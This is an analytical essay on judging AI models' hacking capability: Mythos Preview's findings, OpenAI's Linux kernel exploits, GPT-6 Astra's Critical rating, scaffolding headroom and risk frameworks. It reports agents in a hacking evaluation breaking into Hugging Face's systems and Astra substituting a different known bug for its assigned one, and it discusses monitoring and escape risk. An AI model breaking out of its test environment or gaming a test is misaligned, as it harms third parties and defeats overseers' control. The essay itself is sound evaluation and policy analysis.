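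VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings five months into the project. It counted 202 fixed findings in 113 projects, and a larger number that had been withdrawn or were duplicates. VulnCheck therefore doubts Anthropic's latest true-positive rate of 91.4%. The doubt is reasonable, but the ledger doesn't settle the question, because a duplicate can be a real bug that isn't new. Only the withdrawn reports are likely to be false alarms, and VulnCheck's comparison combines them with the duplicates.

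The share of reported bugs that proved real varied widely between projects. The maintainers of curl received five findings from Mythos Preview. Three were false alarms, one was a bug but not a vulnerability, and one was a vulnerability. With only five reports, the 95% confidence interval for the share that are real vulnerabilities runs from about 1% to 72%. All 112 bugs that Anthropic sent to Firefox from the earlier Opus 4.6 were real. Carlini and colleagues attribute that record to sanitizers, so it probably wouldn't extend to logic bugs.

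The low number of patches is only weak evidence that the other reports are false, because maintainers need time to understand each bug and to write and test a fix. Some told Anthropic that they had too little time and asked it to slow down. An unanswered report isn't evidence that the bug is real, either.

Anthropic also reports that its Glasswing partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in their own software in a month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical severity. The partners are well placed to judge their own code, but the public can't see most of these bugs, and the total comes from Anthropic.

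OpenAI's figures for its October search of the Linux kernel have the same gap between finding and fixing. The company sent maintainers hundreds of reports and proposed patches, starting with the most serious. Besides the 61 flaws that already had fixes when the analysis ended, 43 had patches in preparation and 299 were under public discussion, according to Radar Digital. These figures exclude rejections and partly reflect independent work by kernel developers. Some of the 299 were therefore probably already known to others, in which case OpenAI can claim a working exploit but not a new discovery.

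OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian news report on the run, says that OpenAI also tried the exploits in the hardened set-up of kernelCTF, a Google contest that pays for Linux exploits. Only 21 of them gained administrator rights there. That can look weak because it is about 2% of the 948, but it can also look extraordinary because contestants had demonstrated only 26 such exploits in all of 2026.

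Kernel developers' records support the general claim that AI tools now find many real bugs. TechSpot (2026) reports that each kernel release now fixes nearly 2,000 catalogued vulnerabilities, after several years at about 500. The increase comes from many tools, including some built on Chinese models, so it can't confirm any one company's count.

### Disputes over Mythos Preview

In his post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch a "fantastic PR move". He objected that Anthropic withheld details and that almost none of the vulnerabilities had patches, and he denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding bugs.

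The complaint about missing details is fair, but the claim that the model was no better is too strong. AISI measured a jump over earlier models, and so did XBOW, which sells a product that works with several companies' models. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on XBOW's web benchmark but was far behind it at writing browser exploits on ExploitBench.

AISLE, a company with its own bug-finding system, made the best-known attempt to reproduce the results. In its *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, all eight models tested detected the FreeBSD bug that Mythos Preview had turned into a full attack. One of them uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. Another small open model worked out the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug.

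AISLE gave these models the relevant code and context, which removed most of the search. The detection results are hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a model that flagged all code as unsafe would also have passed the FreeBSD test. And recognising a bug is much easier than building the attack, which Mythos Preview did without help.

AISLE's *System Over Model* answers the first of these objections. The company built nano-analyzer, a simple tool that scans an entire codebase with no hint about where the bugs are. In repeated tests, it detected the same FreeBSD bug using models as small as the 3.6-billion-parameter one. It also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. These are better evidence, because the developers already knew about the showcased bug when they designed the tool. AISLE has published the code, so anyone can measure how many false alarms it raises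 for each real bug.

AISLE also compares official credits, counting three FreeBSD advisories for itself and three for Anthropic around April 2026. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort uses only public records for such comparisons and acknowledges that both companies may have findings they can't yet publish. The tally shows that a rival could find bugs in the same software, but it can't show which system is more capable because it doesn't account for the time or money each company spent.

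AISI's test of Mythos Preview also had critics. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* estimated that each completed attack on the simulated company network cost about $2,900 to $3,500, compared with $1,750 to $2,625 for a human expert. The model's figure is extrapolated from the cost of an older model, and the human's assumes 14 hours of work. At the 20 hours AISI has also given for this attack, the human would cost $2,500 to $3,800. Using the later version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded twice as often, would cut Bowley's figure for the model to about $1,500. Bowley's other criticism, that the network had no active defenders, has held up better.

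### A bug is easier to check than its history

Anyone with the source code and the crashing input can confirm that a memory bug is real without having to trust the company that found it. It is much harder to check how the company found the bug. FreeBSD's advisories, for example, credit "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", but don't specify which version of Claude he used, how many runs it took or what he told it.

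It can even be unclear which model was used. OpenNET attributes OpenAI's kernel run to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber, Slashdot names GPT-6 Cyber, and Radar Digital describes an unreleased model. Examining the exploits wouldn't settle this, because they would look the same whichever model wrote them.

To make its unpublished findings easier to verify later, Anthropic published hashes for several bugs. Each hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document that describes the bug or exploit, and Anthropic promised to release the document within 135 days of reporting the bug. If the document matches the fingerprint, Anthropic must have had it in April and can't have invented the discovery afterwards. A match doesn't prove that the model worked alone or show how many attempts failed.

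Outsiders can verify more of how a result was produced when a company publishes its prompts, complete logs and failures, or when others can run the same model. Restricted access therefore makes claims about method harder to test, even if the company has good safety reasons for it.

### What companies leave out

Selective reporting usually makes a system look better, but companies also withhold successes, sometimes because describing an unpatched bug is dangerous. Anthropic, for example, wouldn't name the virtual machine software in which Mythos Preview had found a way to corrupt the host computer's memory. OpenAI examined 166 of its kernel exploits and found at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted, but it kept the details secret. A security firm may also keep its best methods from competitors. The public record can therefore overstate how reliable a system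 is while understating the most it can do.

A demonstrated success is evidence of capability even if failures go unreported. If a company publishes one working remote attack and hides 10,000 failed attempts, the attack still works. But the hidden failures mean that a success costs more than it appears to, and that somebody else is less likely to be able to repeat it on a new target.

### Existence, rate and headroom

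One confirmed case is enough to show that a system can do something at all. The claims about the FreeBSD attack, XBOW's 48-step chain and OpenAI's kernel exploits are of this kind, so commercial motives matter little once somebody has reproduced the result. Showing that the model did it alone also requires knowing how much humans helped.

Calculating a rate requires a complete list of attempts. The competition's results and AISI's evaluations support claims about rates, but only under the conditions of each test. OpenAI's run supports a rate per suspected flaw on one kernel, and the OpenBSD search gives a rough number of findings per thousand runs. XBOW's acceptance rate covers only reports that its staff had already approved. It doesn't show how likely the system is to break into a given website, because XBOW doesn't say how many sites it tried without success.

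Claims about headroom require the most evidence. They need a comparison with the same model in a simple harness, which none of the five cases in the table includes. AISLE's title, *System Over Model*, also makes a claim about headroom. To test it, someone would still need to run the same small models over the whole FreeBSD codebase in a plain agent, with the same budget and without nano-analyzer.

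## Whether engineered-system results should count in a model's risk rating

A model's risk rating determines which safeguards its developer needs before releasing it, and sometimes before continuing to develop it. The rating may be too low if attackers can build a much better system than the evaluator's harness. But if evaluators credit the model with everything that fuzzers and skilled engineers contributed, the rating may be too high, and defenders could lose access to a model that gives attackers little they didn't already have.

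### What the rules tell testers to do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for hacking ability. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attacks, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The Critical level applies if a "tool-augmented model" can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if a model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

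Tools therefore count, but the framework doesn't specify how many. A debugger clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether thousands of processor cores running fuzzers do. The framework also tells testers to approximate "the full capability" that the attacker in OpenAI's threat model could extract, using a version of the model that almost never refuses, the highest settings and "the best presently-available scaffolds". Taken literally, those scaffolds include Atlantis and the other competition systems, whose code is public.

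The framework also covers agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier, even if OpenAI uses them only internally. OpenAI could therefore rate its Linux kernel pipeline separately from the model inside it, but it can't do this for systems that other companies build.

In the EU, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should do about the most serious risks. Developers can follow the Code or show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the "capabilities of potential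 misuse actors" and the model's expected use. Its examples include scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning (further training) and changes to how much computing power the model can use during a test.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original, which set capability levels and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put the matching safeguards in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy substantially in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and includes rules for risk reports and their outside reviewers. In the versions before the rewrite, Anthropic told testers to consider what a realistic attacker could add, such as scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting.

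Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has testers equip a model with suitable scaffolding so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build with that model.

| Rules | What testers should use | Whose skill and budget |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | The best available scaffolds and highest settings | The high end of the attackers in OpenAI's threat model |
| EU Code, 2025 | State-of-the-art elicitation | Potential misusers, and the model's expected users |
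| Anthropic, before 2026 | Scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting | A realistic attacker |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Suitable scaffolding | People likely to build systems with the model |

None of these rules sets a budget in tokens, dollars or attempts, so two developers could both claim to follow them while giving their models very different budgets.

### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical

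Before Astra, OpenAI had rated none of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, above High. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating.

Some of the evidence came from benchmarks, but Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was hard to interpret because the model may have remembered some of the bugs. In one task, it failed to exploit the bug it was given, recalled a different known bug and used that instead. OpenAI then built a version with 20 newer bugs, and during that test Astra found and used two zero-days. In another internal test, which had 22 targets and where almost all the vulnerabilities were unknown, Astra succeeded on 10 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

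The most relevant evidence for the Critical threshold came from long attacks on real, hardened software. OpenAI used Codex with web access, the highest reasoning setting and up to 64 sub-agents, and gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common tools such as debuggers. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's sandbox and run its own code on the computer. Experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the released version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the released version. A separate attack on an operating system succeeded within 12 hours.

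The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas. Expert guidance therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI saw successful attacks on hardened software while Irregular saw none on fully hardened targets.

This set-up was more than a plain command loop, since dozens of sub-agents could work at once. But it had no purpose-built fuzzing system or fixed sequence of stages, so it was closer to the simple scaffold that Anthropic used with Mythos Preview than to the systems in DARPA's competition. OpenAI could therefore give its highest rating without deciding whether to count results from someone else's engineered system.

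The rating still required judgement because the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, while OpenAI describes two successful attacks in detail and doesn't report how many targets it tried. Irregular's tests also found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. AISI later found that Astra could take over the hardened Zero Energy network when given only a goal. This supports the other route to a Critical rating, although nobody was defending the network.

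### Which safeguards followed

The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's agentic use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the use it covers.

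OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, but the rating wasn't the main reason. Agents taking one of its hacking tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its isolation and monitoring.

Astra's Critical rating led to restricted access and closer monitoring, but OpenAI still released the model to the public on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes encrypted copies of the model, training to resist harmful requests, and monitors that look for unauthorised actions. Only vetted users can access the advanced hacking abilities. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of one broad set of hacking requests.

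### Counting the best demonstrated result

A risk rating could count the best result anyone has shown with a model, since attackers can build, download or pay for similar systems. OpenAI's instruction to use the best available scaffolds comes close to this. AISI argues that policymakers need estimates of the most a model can do instead of its score at one fixed budget. Neither calls for counting every result that a vendor publishes.

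Most of the competition systems used models from several companies, so it isn't clear which model's rating their results should raise. Ordinary fuzzing could also have found more than half of the planted bugs. OpenAI's framework gives a reason to leave those bugs out, because it tracks only "net new" risks. A risk is net new if nobody could have caused the same harm without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021, which included fuzzers.

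The remaining 22 bugs, which only the systems found, are evidence that models added something. But the competition required crashes, whereas OpenAI's examples of High capability involve exploitation or complete attacks. So the competition results alone would not have been enough for a High rating.

Outsiders can't check most of what a private platform such as XBOW's does, so a model's developer shouldn't have to change a rating because of an unverified marketing claim. But if someone independent confirms a result, the platform's secrecy is a weak reason to ignore it, because a well-funded attacker might build something similar.

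Even a verified result may say little about the new model if an older one does just as well in the same system. The extra ability that a release gives an attacker is

$$P(m_{\text{new}}, h^*, b^*) - P(m_{\text{available}}, h^*, b^*)$$

where $m_{\text{available}}$ is the best model the attacker can already use. XBOW's comparison of GPT-5 with its earlier combination of models couldn't measure headroom, but it did measure this kind of difference.

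A rating based only on this difference would miss risk that builds up gradually. If each model is only slightly better than the last, no single release looks dangerous, even after ten releases have together made attacks far easier. Comparing each model to a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, avoids this problem.

### Rating the model in a standard harness

Another view is that the rating should cover only the model, because the people who built the system added the rest of the capability. Developers would test every model in the same simple harness, which would make their ratings comparable. None of the rules above limits ratings in this way. AISI measures time horizons using a similar approach, but only to track progress. Microsoft and AISLE both emphasise how much their own systems contribute, which supports the premise, but neither concludes that ratings should cover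 only the model.

A model always needs some kind of harness, and the evaluator's choice of harness can change the ranking, as automatic coaching did for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench. A standard harness would give every model the same test conditions, but it could still favour one developer's model.

This approach would exclude the competition systems and XBOW's platform. It is least convincing for repeated simple runs such as Anthropic's OpenBSD search, where it is hard to argue that clever engineering added the ability to find the bugs. If a standard test missed those bugs because it stopped after five attempts, the cause would be the test's budget.

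A standard score is still worth publishing because it helps people track progress. But it is a poor basis for deciding on safeguards, since an attacker has no reason to use the evaluator's harness.

### Counting what an attacker could assemble

The EU Code's wording suggests a third approach, which is to count only the systems that a particular kind of attacker could realistically build. Anthropic's earlier policy also suggested this approach, as does AISI's advice to consider differences in attackers' skill and computing power. The threat model in OpenAI's assessment of Astra included both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations.

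The approaches treat the main examples differently:

| System | Best demonstrated result | Standard harness | Realistic attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition systems | Count what fuzzers couldn't find alone | Exclude | Count for anyone who can run the published code |
| XBOW's platform | Count confirmed results | Exclude | Count for attackers who could build something similar |
| A thousand simple runs | Count | Depends on the budget | Count for almost anyone who has the model and the money |

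Whether engineered-system results should count towards the risk from attackers changes over time. Few criminals could have afforded to develop a competition system, but now that the code is public, they would only have to get it running. Chin and colleagues got three Atlantis modules running in a few days each. The teams built their systems for defence, but that makes little difference because an attacker can leave out the patching.

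XBOW's code is private, but attackers may not need it to get much of the same ability. Dhakal and colleagues found that two specialised systems scored only 5 to 10 points above plain Codex on XBOW's public challenges when using similar models. An evaluator could therefore measure most of the specialised systems' performance without the vendors' software.

A serious weakness of this approach is that evaluators have to guess what attackers can do, and models are making engineering easier, as Trail of Bits found when it built its fuzzing lab. Evaluators should therefore ask what an attacker could build with the model's help, and assume that attackers will reuse other people's work, as the NCSC has already seen them do.

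The kind of access matters too. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, OpenAI's framework says testers should also fine-tune the model. An attacker with the weights can do the same, and can run the model unmonitored as often as their computers allow.

This approach fits the purpose of a rating best of the three, because it is based on what people could do with the model once they have it. It does require evaluators to state which attackers they have in mind and how much those attackers could spend.

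### Moving a model across a threshold

In an illustration from AISI, a model solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and perhaps 30% with 50 million. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards at 20% (an invented threshold). Whether the model needs them would then depend on the token budget, because it reaches the threshold only with the larger one. If success rises by the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget, the model crosses the threshold at about 14 million tokens. AISI paid less than 60 dollars for an attempt with 50 million tokens, so an attempt with 14 million would cost less than about 17 dollars if cost is proportional to tokens.

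It also matters which tasks the extra successes come from. With the 2 million token limit, where the model scored 5%, one success takes at most 40 million tokens on average. With 50 million, it could take up to 167 million. If every task has the same chance of success, an attacker would do better to make many short attempts, and the 5% score already shows most of the danger. If the extra successes are on tasks that the model never solves in a short attempt, only tests with the larger budget will reveal them. AISI found both higher success rates and first-time solutions, so evaluators should report which tasks the model solves only with a larger budget.

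### Safety margins

A developer could add a margin to the measured score for abilities the test missed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's policy, argues that a lower bound on a model's abilities isn't enough to show that the model is safe. OpenAI promises in its framework to account for this uncertainty but gives no method or number.

In AISI's illustration, the margin would have to be at least 15 points to raise the 5% score to the threshold. Gains in published comparisons vary too widely to make any one size the obvious choice. The gain was only 3 points when ARTEMIS replaced a simple agent on Cybench, but 25 when Opus 4.6 ran without a spending limit on the harder version of CyberGym. While a 3-point margin would cover little of the second gain, a 25-point margin would put strict safeguards on many models that don't need them.

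The margin should therefore depend on how good the test was. In a framework based on the EU Code, METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, uses larger margins where uncertainty is greater. A developer that has tested a model at several budgets and in two strong systems could justify a smaller margin than one that made five short attempts.

A margin can also be set without a number. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed lower safeguards only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. Similarly, OpenAI tightened security for Astra when it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, more than three weeks before it confirmed that rating. This approach protects against evaluations that underestimate a model's abilities, but "sufficiently far" and "cannot rule out" leave the developer a lot of discretion.

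### Curves and new ratings

Developers could also publish a curve of success against budget instead of a single score. OpenAI already does this for Astra on ExploitGym, plotting the share of working exploits against the number of tokens the model writes. Readers can then look up the success rate at the budget they think an attacker would have. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the test hasn't reached the model's limit.

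A curve for one harness can't show what a better system would add. A second curve for a strong public system and a line for what that system achieves without a model would help. AISI suggests that evaluators may eventually be able to extend curves beyond the budgets they can afford. Such estimates would need regular checks against long runs, because success rates can't rise at the same speed forever.

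People will build new systems around a model after its release, so the model's rating may need to change even if the model doesn't. In its framework, OpenAI promises to follow advances in elicitation and to reassess its evaluations "as needed", but it doesn't define what would make a reassessment necessary. A sensible trigger would be an independently confirmed result that exceeds the developer's own score on the same tasks by more than the safety margin.

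By that standard, XBOW's report on GPT-5 would not have changed the rating, because XBOW used different tasks, but it would have given OpenAI a good reason to test GPT-5 on more websites. Re-rating a model is also useful only if the developer can still act on the new rating. A developer can add safeguards or restrict access to a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

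### Testing by outside firms

Tests by outsiders before release could reduce the need to re-rate models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the EU Code's requirement for independent external evaluations. A developer is exempt if it can show its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The exemption for similar models relies partly on comparable benchmark scores, but models with similar scores in a simple harness may differ much more in an engineered system.

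Irregular's tests of Astra are an example of outside testing, but Irregular used its own test suites and reported more cautious results than OpenAI did. In November 2026, OpenAI began a programme that places outside assessors inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the programme's subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so the programme doesn't address headroom in hacking.

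To measure that headroom, a developer could give an unreleased model to the teams with the strongest systems, such as XBOW, Theori or Team Atlanta, and have each team compare it with an older model and a simple harness on the same private tasks. An independent evaluator would need to choose the tasks and publish the failures, because the vendors benefit from showing that their systems add a lot. The tests would also need strong isolation. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a hacking evaluation, and a more capable system with a larger budget gives a model more ways to escape.
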